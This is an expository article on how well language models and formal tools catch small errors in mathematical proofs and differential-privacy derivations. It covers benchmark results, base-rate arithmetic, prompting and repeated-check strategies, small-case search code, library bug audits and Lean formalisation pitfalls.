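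Models can struggle to locate an error even when given a correct solution. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, gave models solutions known to be wrong and asked for the first wrong step. On 2,077 solutions to advanced school problems, GPT-4o found it 39% of the time, and 44% when also given a correct solution. Llama 3.1 405B improved from 24% to 40% with the correct solution. Random guessing would score about 10%. On easier word problems with shorter solutions, the correct solution raised GPT-4o's score from 54% to 64%.

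Showing a model a correct solution helps it find the error only a little, because the correct solution may take a different route from the one being checked. In one example, the correct solution has three steps, while the wrong one has six and introduces an extra unknown. The study was published in November 2025 and used models that are now old. Every solution the models had to check contained an error, so the study doesn't measure how often they report errors in correct solutions.

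Models may also write a flawed argument when asked to prove a false statement. For the 2025 benchmark BrokenMath, Petrov and colleagues altered theorems to make them false and gave them to models. The best model still produced a "proof" about 29% of the time, according to *Theorist Toolbox* (2026). BrokenMath tests whether a model questions the statement it is given, which is a different skill from finding a bad step in someone else's proof.

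### Why accuracy alone misleads

Errors are much rarer in most practical settings than in these benchmarks. Suppose a checker that catches 80% of wrong derivations and flags 10% of correct ones reads 1,000 derivations, 50 of which are wrong.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong derivations | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Correct derivations | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Total | 865 | 135 | 1,000 |

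The checker gives the right verdict on 895 derivations, so its accuracy is 89.5%. A checker that accepted everything would have an accuracy of 95% but find no errors.

The checker is still useful, because only 1.2% of the derivations it accepts are wrong (10 of 865), compared with 5% before the check. But someone has to review 135 rejected derivations to find 40 errors, and 70% of the warnings are false. If half of the 1,000 derivations were wrong, the same checker would raise 400 correct warnings and 50 false ones, so only 11% of its warnings would be false. A benchmark with many wrong derivations therefore makes a checker's warnings look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use.

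The measured rates for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 illustrate the same problem. On 1,000 proofs, 50 of them invalid, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort would find about 37 errors and wrongly flag 200 valid proofs. Claude would find 19 errors and wrongly flag 34 valid proofs. Claude would miss more than twice as many errors as GPT-5.5, yet its accuracy would be 93%, against 79% for GPT-5.5. If half the proofs were invalid, GPT-5.5 would be more accurate, at 76% against 67%.

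Which checker is better depends on how much harm missed errors and false alarms do. GPT-5.5 would find about 18 more errors than Claude but raise 166 more false alarms, roughly nine for each extra error. That trade is worthwhile if a missed error would expose people's data and a review takes a few minutes, but not if reviewers get so many false alarms that they start to ignore all warnings.

In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge flagged 29 errors in AI-written proofs, and experts confirmed 26 of them. This 90% is not a detection rate, because it leaves out the errors the judge missed, and it would fall if the same judge read proofs with fewer mistakes. All three false alarms arose because the judge compared the proofs with a human proof that covered both squares and cubes. It objected that the AI had left out the cubes, although the statements to be proved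 concerned only squares.

### A reversed condition that was never there

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten mathematical results with arguments produced by a model. An early audit of one proof, on the repetition of quantum games, reported that a condition in a lemma was reversed, which would have been a natural example of a one-symbol error in a printed proof. The auditors withdrew the objection later that month. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains what went wrong with the objection.

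Let Wᵢ be the event that the players win game i, and let W_D be the event that they win every game in a set D. The condition in the manuscript is

average of Pr[not Wᵢ | W_D] over all games i outside D > δ.

The manuscript uses W with a bar over it to mean "not Wᵢ". The software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, which turned the probability of losing into the probability of winning.

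The difference matters to an argument that adds games to D one at a time. If the average chance of losing is above δ, at least one game outside D has a chance of losing above δ. Adding that game to D multiplies the probability of winning every game in D by less than 1 − δ. This doesn't follow without the bar. For example, if the players always win every game, the average chance of winning is 1, but adding games to D never lowers the probability of winning them all.

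The objection was therefore reasonable for the formula the auditors worked from, but that formula was not in the manuscript. Sienicki and Sienicki took part in the original audit, so they are reporting their own mistake, which makes their account more credible. Their later review found no confirmed error in the proof.

A reader who assumed the usual form of the lemma would have avoided this false alarm, but the same assumption can make a reader miss a deliberate edit. Checking the typeset page shows whether the error is real. Experiments on altered derivations need the same check, because a lost bar or minus sign can create an unintended error or remove a planted one.

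### How planted errors differ from natural ones

Planted errors make measurement easier. The experimenter knows where the error is and has a correct version of the same proof, so differences in topic or writing style cannot affect the comparison. But planted errors may not resemble the mistakes a checker will meet in practice, which is why Pandit and colleagues used only natural errors.

Small errors also occur naturally in proofs. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a typo in a proof in quantum complexity theory. The proof gives the condition as k ≥ md, but a later step needs k ≥ 400md. The conclusion holds as printed under the stronger condition.

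*KAPPA* (2026) contains a similar case from a statistics paper, where one condition compares gradients at points whose norms differ by a factor of two. For one family of functions, the condition holds only if a parameter β is at least about 2.585, but the result is supposed to cover every β above 2. Changing the factor from two to three makes the condition hold for all of these values. As with the private mean, the proof fails because of one constant, but the claim may still be true.

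Other slips are harmless because the surrounding text makes the intended meaning clear. The examples in *Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit* (2026) include a wrong index in a sum and a wrong inequality, neither of which affects the result. The surrounding text can also make planted edits easy to detect. If someone reverses an inequality in one line but leaves the next line alone, the two lines contradict each other. But the n-1 edit changes the definition of the algorithm, and nothing else in the question conflicts with it.

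Many natural errors are omissions rather than wrong symbols. A weaker checker accepted two solutions with omissions from Pandit and colleagues' collection. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equation at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 left out one branch of a case analysis.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, found that each of eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash relied on at least one important claim without justifying it. Some of these claims came with phrases such as "fundamental result", which a simple search can find. Others applied a real theorem in a setting where its conditions don't hold. This second kind of error is similar to the altered composition rule in the privacy benchmark. The researchers' detection tool, which searches for such phrases and has a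 model judge each one, found a problem in only four of the eight proofs. Eight proofs from one model are too few to estimate how common each kind of error is.

Newer models also miss naturally occurring gaps. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) reports that several independent AI reviews overlooked gaps in two cases of an argument. The gaps were discovered in August 2026 while GPT-5.6 Sol was formalising the paper, and the model repaired them.

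It isn't clear from the results so far whether planted errors are easier to find than natural ones. Detection rates were high for the flawed solutions from Recchia and colleagues, but the problems were also easier than those in the later benchmarks. A fair comparison would test the same models on planted and natural errors in proofs of similar length and difficulty.

### What a doubtful label does to a score

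Every detection rate assumes that the answer key is right. Suppose a checker has a true detection rate d and a true false alarm rate f, and that a share u of the derivations labelled wrong are in fact correct. If the checker treats these like any other correct derivations, its measured detection rate is

(1 − u)d + uf.

With d = 80%, f = 10% and u = 10%, the measured rate is 73%. A perfect checker would score 90%, while a checker that rejected everything would score 100%. The doubtful label on the n-1 question has this effect on a small scale.

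The opposite mistake occurs when the key overlooks errors. If a share v of the derivations labelled correct are in fact wrong, the measured false alarm rate is

(1 − v)f + vd.

With v = 10%, the same checker appears to have a false alarm rate of 17% instead of 10%. Under this key, the apparent rate would be even higher if the checker were better at finding errors.

The AI system in *KAPPA* (October 2026) recorded issues on eight of twelve results in a statistics paper, although the answer key listed only one. Scoring against the key would count most of these as false alarms. But the researchers checked all of them by hand, and the journal version of the statistics paper adds a missing condition to two of the results.

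Some labels depend on how strict the reader is. Pandit and colleagues count a step as wrong if its justification is insufficient, whereas Kong and colleagues accept a proof whose only faults are easy to repair. A checker that rejects every imperfect proof would therefore score higher under the stricter rule, even though it behaves the same way under both.

Unstated conventions cause similar trouble. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (June 2026) tested a system that checks each step separately. The system detected all 10 invalid proofs but also rejected 3 of the 11 valid ones. One of those 3 divides by the diagonal entries of a matrix that the problem describes only as positive semi-definite. Such a matrix can have zeros on its diagonal, which would make the division impossible. The human expert had assumed that the entries are positive, as is usual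 for the matrices in question.

If we relabel that proof as invalid, the false alarm rate falls from 27% to 20%, and the system has detected 11 errors out of 11. One label can change the result this much because the test is so small. Even detecting 10 errors out of 10 is consistent with a checker that misses as many as a quarter of all errors.

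## Prompts, references and repeated checks that help a model catch the change

Models catch more errors when the prompt supplies a relevant theorem or asks for a particular kind of check. Repeating a check can also help, but only if the model doesn't make the same mistake every time.

### Supplying the theorem

Wang and colleagues tested two kinds of help on the 18 research-level privacy questions with the lowest accuracy. In one condition, they put the relevant theorem or definition in the prompt, told the model it could use it if applicable, and asked for a citation wherever it did. In the other, software searched the source papers and added the passages it found. Both raised accuracy, but supplying the theorem or definition directly helped more. Search results are noisier but closer to what a real user would have.

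The size of the gain is hard to interpret. A question can end up among the 18 hardest partly through bad luck, so some scores might rise on a second attempt without any help. Accuracy can also rise because a model accepts more true claims, even if it catches no more edits.

Someone also has to know which theorem to quote. For the altered rule about consecutive parts, the natural choice is parallel composition, which requires every pair of parts to be disjoint. Quoting it would put the correct condition next to the weaker one, but a user who knows to do this has already done much of the checking. In a small study by Chu and colleagues, six novices and three experts wrote a private program with ChatGPT's help. All six novices submitted programs that broke their stated guarantee. The experts succeeded, even when ChatGPT's first attempt was invalid, because they could see what was wrong and ask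 for a specific correction.

A single example can also help. On report-noisy-max with Laplace noise, it raised GPT-5-Minimal's accuracy from 0.573 to 0.737 and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 0.514 to 0.661. Half of these questions contain false claims, so doubling the accuracy and subtracting 1 gives the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, which would be 100 percentage points for a perfect checker. That difference rose from 15 to 47 points for GPT-5-Minimal and from 3 to 32 for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

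The example describes a mechanism that adds noise of scale 2/ε to scores with sensitivity 1, and states without proof that the mechanism is ε-differentially private. The usual mistake on these questions is to leave out the 2, so the example supplies the constant that the models were missing. It probably wouldn't help them catch an edit to another part of the algorithm.

### Whether a quoted theorem can mislead

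Quoting the theorem might also make the problem worse. If a model already tends to read the altered line as the standard one, seeing the standard line could strengthen that tendency.

In MATH-Perturb, Huang and colleagues altered competition problems and showed models the original problem and its solution before the altered version. Nearly every model improved when the original method still worked after the edit. When the edit made that method inapplicable, the large proprietary models corrected 24% to 40% of their earlier errors, but they also failed on problems they had previously solved, adding new errors equal to 18% to 40% of the original number. For most models, the net gain was less than 5%.

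Yan and colleagues found that showing nine models the original problem and solution raised their scores on altered school-level problems by about 5 points on average. The instruction to follow the literal meaning raised the same models' scores by about 8 points, and combining the two raised them by 12.5, roughly the sum of the separate gains. Showing five examples of other altered problems raised scores by 10 points. Those examples don't contain the standard form of the problem being solved, so they probably help by making the model more alert to small changes. Even with this help, scores stayed more than 30 points below those on the original problems.

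Worked solutions to similar problems can make a model less accurate. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave such solutions to small and medium-sized open reasoning models as examples. One example lowered accuracy on a 2025 mathematics competition by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three examples lowered it by up to 35 points. One target problem allowed two people to sit side by side but not three in a row. After seeing an example about adjacent pairs, the model applied the stricter rule that no two people may be adjacent. This resembles replacing "each part is disjoint from the next" with "all parts are disjoint".

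Their method separates comparing the problems from solving the target. The model first lists how the example and the target differ, then works out which techniques still apply, and finally solves the target without access to the example's solution. With this method, GPT-4.1's score on the competition rose from 34% to 48%, while o1-mini's rose by only 2.7 points. The method also uses more computation than a direct answer, which may account for part of the gain.

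A theorem may mislead a model less than a worked solution does, because it is shorter and lists its conditions. The privacy experiment doesn't show whether this is true, since overall accuracy can rise even if the theorem causes some new false acceptances. A better test would count, as Huang and colleagues did, how many correct answers become wrong once the theorem is in the prompt.

### Prompts that ask for a particular check

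*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested two leading models and four smaller open ones on olympiad-level proofs. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of correct proofs accepted, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs, which they did at a rate 13 points higher on average than the leading models. The two groups' average false alarm rates differed by only about 1 point.

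The smaller models often accepted a flawed proof by repeating its bad step as if it were valid. In other cases, they invented an argument that filled the gap and then gave the proof credit for it. The researchers had an AI coding agent search for prompts that would prevent this, using 140 flawed proofs and GPT-OSS-120B as the checker. It produced twelve prompts that use different approaches. For example:

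- One tells the checker to quote a few sentences, analyse them, and repeat until it has covered the whole proof.
- Another asks for a small counterexample to every lemma.
- A third asks the checker to repair the proof, then reject it if any specific repair was necessary.

The repair prompt uses the model's tendency to fix proofs by requiring it to report any change it would otherwise make silently, such as replacing n-1 with n. This works only if the model detects that it has made a change.

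At least one of the twelve prompts found the right error in 137 of the 140 proofs, although the paper's introduction gives 135. No single prompt did as well, and the strictest found it in 108. With the same prompts, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B flagged 137 proofs and Qwen3.5-35B flagged 90, and about 85% of the errors they reported matched the reference descriptions. GPT-5 Mini wrote those descriptions, and the researchers checked only 15 of them by hand.

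The prompts are too strict to use on their own, since some make models reject up to 37% of correct proofs. Strictness affects leading models too. An existing step-by-step prompt made GPT-5.2 reject so many correct proofs that its balanced accuracy fell by 27 points.

The researchers therefore searched for a second set of prompts with a less strict rule for rejecting proofs. The model answers a general question five times and seven specialised questions once each, and a proof is rejected if the model objects in at least five of the twelve answers. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% on one collection of proofs. The share of proofs on which it gave the same verdict three times in a row rose from 77% to 92%. Merging all the questions into one long prompt hardly helped.

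One of the specialised questions, which suits altered privacy claims particularly well, asks the checker to name each theorem a proof uses, list the theorem's conditions, and find where the proof establishes each one. For the rule about consecutive parts, the model would have to find a statement that parts 1 and 3 are disjoint, and the only support for that is the word "partition". Nobody has reported a test of these prompts on privacy claims.

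### Checking smaller pieces

A prompt can also make a checker's task smaller. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, had a model rewrite a proof as separate blocks, each with its premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checked each block on its own, and a final step combined the objections. In one olympiad solution, an early result showed that a set could not contain both d and -d. A later step treated this as meaning that all nonzero members had the same sign. The model flagged the mismatch once both statements were in the same block.

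GPT-5.5 found 66% of the 24 errors in 16 AI-written research proofs after the proofs were rewritten, and 54% when it read the originals. The difference is about three errors, so it is weak evidence by itself, but rewriting also did better on a larger set of published papers. Even there, GPT-5.4 mini missed about 40% of the known errors after eight runs.

When a model rewrites an altered derivation, it may write the standard formula into the block instead of the altered one. That formula would then pass the later check even though it isn't in the original. Barkallah and colleagues include an optional step that compares the rewritten proof with the source and fixes any differences. Results on olympiad solutions were worse without this step. For a short formula, it would be safer to have a program compare the symbols, since a model could miss the same change twice.

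### The arithmetic of repeated checks

Suppose a checker detects a wrong derivation 20% of the time and rejects a correct one 5% of the time. If five runs are independent and one objection is enough to reject, the detection rate becomes

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

If five independent runs each have a 5% false alarm rate and a flag from any run counts, the combined false alarm rate is 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%. A majority vote is less likely than a single run to catch the error, because at least three of the five runs would have to find an error that each usually misses.

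| | One run | Five runs, any objection | Five runs, majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong derivations rejected | 20% | 67% | 6% |
| Correct derivations rejected | 5% | 23% | 0.1% |

If 50 out of 1,000 derivations are wrong, one run of the checker gives about 10 correct warnings and 48 false ones. Rejecting every derivation flagged in at least one of five runs gives about 34 correct warnings and 215 false ones. This catches more than three times as many errors, but the share of warnings that are correct falls from 17% to 14%.

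*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two rules on olympiad-level proofs. Adding runs made almost no difference under majority voting, but it steadily improved results when any objection was enough to reject a proof. The best version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops at the first error. On 1,000 proofs, it raised GPT-5-mini's detection rate from about 66% to 82% and its false alarm rate from 8% to 15%.

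Some of those false alarms were real errors that the human graders had missed. The researchers reviewed 20 of GPT-5's apparent false alarms and judged that 9 identified critical errors, 9 identified minor ones and only 2 were nonsense. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were nonsense. Extra runs of a strong model therefore produce fewer mistaken reports than the scores suggest, but this does not hold for a weak model.

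GPT-5-mini's scores rise far less than they would if the checks were independent. Seven independent checks, each as good as the first, would detect more than 99.9% of the flawed proofs and reject 45% of the correct ones. The comparison is rough, because most of the seven checks focus on only part of the proof, but it suggests that their verdicts are strongly correlated.

### When every run makes the same mistake

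When a checker catches 20% of errors on average, the benefit of running it repeatedly depends on whether it misses the same errors each time. If it has an independent 20% chance of catching each error on each run, five runs will catch about 67% of them. But if it always catches the same fifth of the errors and never the rest, any number of runs will still catch only 20%.

The altered rule about consecutive parts is close to the second case. Four of the five models accepted it in every run, so rejecting the rule after a single objection would have changed none of their verdicts. Five failures don't prove that a model can never catch the change, since a model with a 20% chance per run would fail all five about a third of the time. But if all four models had that chance, all 20 runs would fail only about 1% of the time. Combining different models would hardly have helped either, because the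 fifth model objected only once.

Three models also gave the same answer to the n-1 question in every run. That answer is correct if deleting a record keeps the others in order, so a different answer in a sixth run would not necessarily have been better.

Other experiments also show that repetition can stop helping early. On the 16 research proofs from Barkallah and colleagues, GPT-5.5 found about 54% of the errors with the plain prompt, and extra runs added almost nothing. With the rewritten proofs, extra runs raised the figure from 66% to 71%. Naik and colleagues found that running their best single prompt twelve times did worse than running the mixed set. When a model was unsure about a proof, the number of objections stayed near the threshold, and the final verdict could change between attempts.

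The results for each question can therefore show whether more runs are worth paying for. Repetition should help if the model catches most errors only some of the time, but if it catches each error either every time or never, the next run should use a different method.

### A procedure for range errors

A different method can be quite simple for an altered summation range. The procedure below has the model work out the range's effect before it recalls a theorem. The example uses block totals with the "+ 1" missing from the lower limit, two-hour blocks, and values between 0 and 1. The claim is that adding noise of scale 1/ε to each total gives ε-differential privacy under the replace-one relation.

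1. **Copy the limits exactly.** The b-th total runs from (b-1)m to bm, where m = 2.
2. **Expand the sum for n = 1, 2 and 3.** Here n is the number of blocks. The first total is x₁ + x₂, since there is no x₀. The second is x₂ + x₃ + x₄, and the third is x₄ + x₅ + x₆.
3. **List which terms contain each record.** Records 2 and 4 are in two totals, and the others are in one.
4. **Write down two neighbouring datasets.** Choose a record with the most appearances and change only its value, as in (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).
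5. **Recompute the bound.** The totals are (1, 1, 0) for the first dataset and (0, 0, 0) for the second, so the sensitivity is at least 2. No record is in more than two totals for any number of blocks, so it is exactly 2. The privacy loss is 2ε and the claim is false.
6. **Compare the result with the known theorem.** The standard formula starts each block at (b-1)m + 1, which puts every record in one total and gives a sensitivity of 1. The missing "+ 1" explains the difference.

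Expanding only one case can hide the error, because with a single block every record appears once and the altered formula looks correct. Checking the rule about consecutive parts requires three parts, since with only two, "disjoint from the next" and "all disjoint" mean the same thing. Small cases can refute a claim but not prove it, so the model still needs a general argument before accepting it.

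The procedure doesn't reject every unusual range. If the lower limit is (b-1)m + 2, step 3 shows that each record is in at most one total, so the model should accept the privacy claim.

It also exposes the missing assumption in the n-1 question, because the model has to choose whether the remaining records keep their order to write down a neighbour in step 4. The model should then report that the answer depends on this choice.

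### Which steps have evidence behind them

Nobody has reported a test of the whole procedure, and the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. The quote-and-analyse prompt from Naik and colleagues combines exact copying with instructions to be strict and not to fill gaps, so its results don't separate the effect of copying from that of the other instructions. Copying could also fail if the model writes the standard limits instead of the ones it was given.

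The prompt that asks for simple counterexamples to lemmas is the closest test of the small cases. With GPT-OSS-120B, it raised very few false alarms but missed many errors, perhaps partly because it covers only stated lemmas, whereas a range error can occur anywhere. GPT-5-High built a correct counterexample for overlapping histogram bins without that instruction, so at least one model can carry out step 4 when it detects that overlap matters.

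For sums over fixed positions, counting the terms that contain each record and recomputing the bound is mathematically sound. It is unknown whether instructing models to do this makes them more accurate. A model can still miscount, and a short program can expand the sum and count the terms more reliably.

Leaving the theorem until last is a reasonable precaution, but the evidence for it is indirect. Wang, Liang and colleagues had the model compare the two problems first, so their results favour hiding the old solution while the model works, which differs slightly from postponing the comparison. A model may also recall a famous theorem that isn't in the prompt, though changing the names and symbols might make that less likely.

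A fair test would compare the procedure with an equally long instruction to check the claim carefully. It should include edited formulas that are still private as well as false ones, to show whether the model detects errors better or just rejects more formulas.

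## Checking the claim with code and with proof software

A program that adds up a list follows the limits in its code exactly, however unusual they are, and proof software is just as literal. Both prevent misreadings such as taking n-1 for n, but someone still has to translate the claim into code and may introduce an error or an unstated assumption in doing so.

### Searching small cases

The simplest check computes a function on every small dataset and on all of its neighbours, then returns the largest change between neighbours. The programmer supplies the function, a few allowed values, a maximum dataset size and a rule that lists a dataset's neighbours.

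```
largest_change(f, values, max_size, neighbours):
    worst = 0
    for size = 1 to max_size:
        for every list D of that size with entries from values:
            for every list E in neighbours(D):
                worst = max(worst, |f(D) - f(E)|)
    return worst

shortened_sum(D):
    return the sum of D[i] for i from 1 to length(D) - 1

delete_keep_order(D):
    return every list made by deleting one entry of D

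delete_any_order(D):
    return every reordering of every list in delete_keep_order(D)
```

With the values -1, 0 and 1, which correspond to C = 1, the search gives these results.

| Records in the sum | Neighbours | Datasets of up to 2 records | Datasets of up to 4 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Delete one, any order | 1 | 1 |
| All but the last | Delete one, keep order | 1 | 1 |
| All but the last | Delete one, any order | 1 | 3 |
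| The first three | Delete one, keep order | 1 | 2 |

For the sum that leaves out the last record, the result is 1 or 3, depending on which neighbour rule the programmer chooses. Whether the altered private mean keeps its guarantee also depends on this rule, which the search cannot select. In most programming languages, deleting an entry from a list leaves the others in order, so a programmer who writes the obvious code may unknowingly choose the rule that preserves order.

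A change larger than the claimed sensitivity bound refutes that bound, and the search can print the two datasets so that anyone can confirm the result by hand. Refuting the privacy guarantee still requires finding an output event that violates it.

A search that finds no large change proves nothing about datasets larger than the ones it checked. With at most two records, the order doesn't affect the shortened sum, and the search returns 1 under both rules. A sum over the first 99 records shows no large change until the dataset has 100 records, and an exhaustive search at that length would have to check about 5 × 10⁴⁷ lists, even with only three possible values per record.

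For a plain sum, the largest change always occurs at the ends of the interval, so testing only -1 and 1 is enough. To check whether a program clips its input, the test values must also include one outside the interval. Small whole numbers will not reveal the rounding errors that large floating-point sums can produce.

### Testing the code that runs

The search above tests a formula, but privacy software also cleans data, sets parameters and divides the privacy budget, and an error in any of these steps can break the guarantee. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) introduces Re:cord-play, a tool that inspects a program while it runs. The developer marks the functions that add noise, marks any values that should not depend on the data, and supplies two neighbouring datasets.

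The tool first runs the program on one dataset and records the exact input, the parameters, the noisy output and the state of the random number generator at each call to a noise function. It then runs the program on the neighbouring dataset, but makes each noise function return the output from the first run. Everything outside the noise functions should now behave identically, so the tool reports an error if the program calls different noise functions or if a marked value changes. It also reports an error if the inputs to a noise function differ between the runs by more than the declared sensitivity.

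In one of the paper's examples, a program doubles a count and then adds noise scaled for a sensitivity of 1. With three records in one dataset and four in the other, the inputs to the noise function are 6 and 8. The tool compares these inputs before the noise is added, so their difference of 2 reveals the error after one run on each dataset.

Cebere and colleagues audited 12 open-source libraries and reported 13 privacy violations. Several resemble altered derivations, since one constant or one variable is wrong:

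- **Private-PGM.** An algorithm called JAM scores candidates by the difference between two errors. Replacing a record can move each error by 2, in opposite directions, so the score has sensitivity 4. The library uses a smaller value. The original research code has the right one, so the mistake probably arose when someone moved the code.
- **Diffprivlib.** The linear regression code should base a sensitivity on whichever end of a feature's range is larger in size, but it uses only the lower end. For a feature between 0 and 10, this gives a sensitivity of 0 instead of 100, and so no noise.
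- **SmartNoise SDK.** A function clips the data, then computes the covariance from the unclipped original. One extreme record can change the result by any amount.
- **MOSTLY AI.** Two mechanisms read the same column and each uses the full budget, but the software counts it only once. The loss can be 2ε instead of ε.

The audit also found that Opacus, a library for training models with differential privacy, uses the exact dataset size in a calculation, although that size is private under add/remove. It found no violations in the parts of OpenDP, JAX Privacy and Google's library that it covered.

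Some reported errors do not weaken privacy. SmartNoise SQL, for example, leaves out a logarithm when it adds up privacy losses, so it overestimates the total. Users therefore get less accurate results than their privacy budget allows.

A clean result covers only the two datasets supplied and the parts of the program that ran. The covariance bug in SmartNoise shows up only if one dataset contains an outlier. The tool also accepts any pair as neighbours, so it adds nothing to what the small-case search showed about the n-1 question. Given a declared sensitivity of 1 and the dataset (1, 1, -1), the shortened sum passes when the neighbour is (1, -1) and fails when it is (-1, 1).

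### Tests that see only the outputs

An output-only audit runs a program many times on each of two neighbouring datasets and compares how often some event occurs. It needs no access to the code, and it can detect faults inside the noise functions themselves, which basic Re:cord-play assumes are correct. But it needs many runs, and someone has to find a pair of datasets and an event that reveal the fault.

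Detecting the error in the altered private mean by running the code can take many runs. In the earlier example with unrelated record orders and ε = 1, the estimate exceeds 0.5 with probability 1.22% on one dataset and 0.35% on the other. The guarantee limits the first probability to 2.72 × 0.35%, or 0.95%. To have an 80% chance of showing that 1.22% is above this limit, at the 5% significance level, a tester would need about 33,000 runs on each dataset. That assumes the tester already knows which datasets and which event to use.

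Some violations cannot be detected by any such test. For example, if the lower limit of a moving weekly total is one too low, an hour falls in 169 totals while the noise scale allows for 168. At ε = 1, the loss exceeds the claimed bound only if nearly all 169 noise draws fall on the same side of zero, which has a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰. Counting the totals that contain each hour shows the violation immediately.

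Cebere and colleagues also offer a compromise for noise functions that the developer does not trust. Their tool records the inputs to each noise function, samples that function alone many times, and combines the estimated losses, so it does not have to rerun the whole program for every sample.

### Programs that prove privacy

Another approach analyses the code without running it on data. It asks how the noise in a second run would have to change for both runs to give the same output. Suppose the Laplace mechanism adds noise η to an exact answer q, and the neighbouring dataset has the answer q′. The outputs match if the second run's noise is

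η′ = η + q − q′.

As in the earlier proof for the Laplace mechanism, moving noise of scale b by a distance d causes a privacy loss of at most d/b. For a longer program, the software tracks how far apart each variable's values are in the two runs, adds up the privacy losses, and checks that both runs take the same branches.

An early tool, LightDP, could check such a proof, but a person had to specify how far to shift each noise draw. *CheckDP* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2020) automated this step. A user supplies the program, the claimed ε and how much each input can differ between neighbours. CheckDP proposes a set of shifts, searches for inputs on which they fail, and revises them. It ends with either a proof or a counterexample, which consists of two neighbouring inputs and an output. Separate programs then confirm the result.

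One of CheckDP's test programs computes a partial sum. CheckDP proved the correct version private in 5.6 seconds by shifting the noise to cancel the change in the sum. For a faulty version, it took 3.7 seconds to find a counterexample with the inputs (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) and the output 0. The same pair of inputs would not expose an error in a sum that leaves out the last record, because that sum is 0 for both, so each altered program needs its own search.

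Another test changes one line of the sparse vector technique so that it publishes a noisy answer itself instead of the gap between that answer and the noisy threshold. If the published answer is 3, a reader learns that the noisy threshold is at most 3. The "below" reports then also reveal information about the data, although the privacy accounting assigns them no privacy loss. CheckDP found a counterexample for the faulty version in 5.7 seconds.

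The tool found a counterexample for each of the nine faulty programs in the study, all within 15 seconds. Two tools that rely on sampling failed on three of the programs even after hours of searching. One of those three was claimed to satisfy differential privacy with ε = 1 but only satisfied it with ε = 1.1, a difference too small for sampling to detect.

CheckDP can still miss an error in the assumptions a user supplies. If a user enters the shortened sum as a single number that changes by at most C, the tool doesn't check that bound. Its sparse vector programs also compare input lists position by position and treat their length as public, so a question about deleting records from a dataset whose size is private would need a different setup.

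Few developers have adopted formal tools of this kind. Cebere and colleagues attribute this to the need to learn an unfamiliar language and rewrite existing software in it. Libraries such as OpenDP and Tumult Analytics take a related but more practical approach, in which users combine approved operations and the library tracks the sensitivity.

More recent work uses general proof software. *Machine-Checked Finite Differential Privacy in Lean* proves the basic rules of differential privacy, including post-processing and a form of parallel composition for disjoint data. Its proofs have to include conditions that written proofs often skip, such as the fact that probabilities are never negative.

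### Why a proof assistant cannot overlook an index

Lean is a proof assistant, a language in which people or models write mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. A program called the kernel rechecks every step of the finished proof. The kernel has only a couple of thousand lines of code, according to the lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*. An unreliable model can write the proof without making the kernel's check less reliable.

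The proof assistant's kernel treats a sum to n and a sum to n-1 as different expressions, however familiar the formula looks. A theorem about one applies to the other only if the proof also shows that they are equal, and in general they are not.

Models are much less dependable on the same material. For *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 introduced single small edits into correct Lean proofs, such as swapping two similar hypotheses. The researchers kept 50 pairs in which Lean accepted the original and rejected the edited proof. Models had to pick the correct proof from each pair in both orders to get credit, so random guessing would score 25%.

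| Model | Correct choices on single edits |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 16% |
| Gödel-Prover-V2-32B | 8% |

The models in the last two rows were built to write Lean proofs, so being trained to write proofs did not make them good at judging them. All of these models are now old. Lean's perfect score was guaranteed, because the researchers discarded every edit that Lean accepted. The edits were all to proofs, and Lean is not guaranteed to catch a change to the statement being proved.

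### How the error can move into the translation

Formalisation means rewriting a statement or proof in a language like Lean. Lean's kernel checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement matches the one on paper. Summation ranges are easy to get wrong. In Lean, `Finset.range n` is the set of whole numbers from 0 to n-1. It has n members, so it looks right for a sum of n terms, but the records in the private mean are numbered from 1.

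| Range in Lean | Indices | Records numbered 0 to n-1 | Records numbered 1 to n |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Finset.range n` | 0 to n-1 | Full sum | Omits the last record and adds x₀ |
| `Finset.range (n-1)` | 0 to n-2 | Omits the last record | Omits the last two records and adds x₀ |
| `Finset.Icc 1 n` | 1 to n | Omits the first record and adds xₙ | Full sum |

If x is a function on the whole numbers, Lean accepts x₀ because the function has a value there. If the translator sets that unused value to 0 and writes the standard sum with `Finset.range n`, the result equals the sum that stops at n-1. The altered mean is still private if the records keep their order, so Lean could accept a valid privacy proof for the wrong algorithm. Writing out the formal sum for n = 3 and comparing it with the paper would reveal the mistake.

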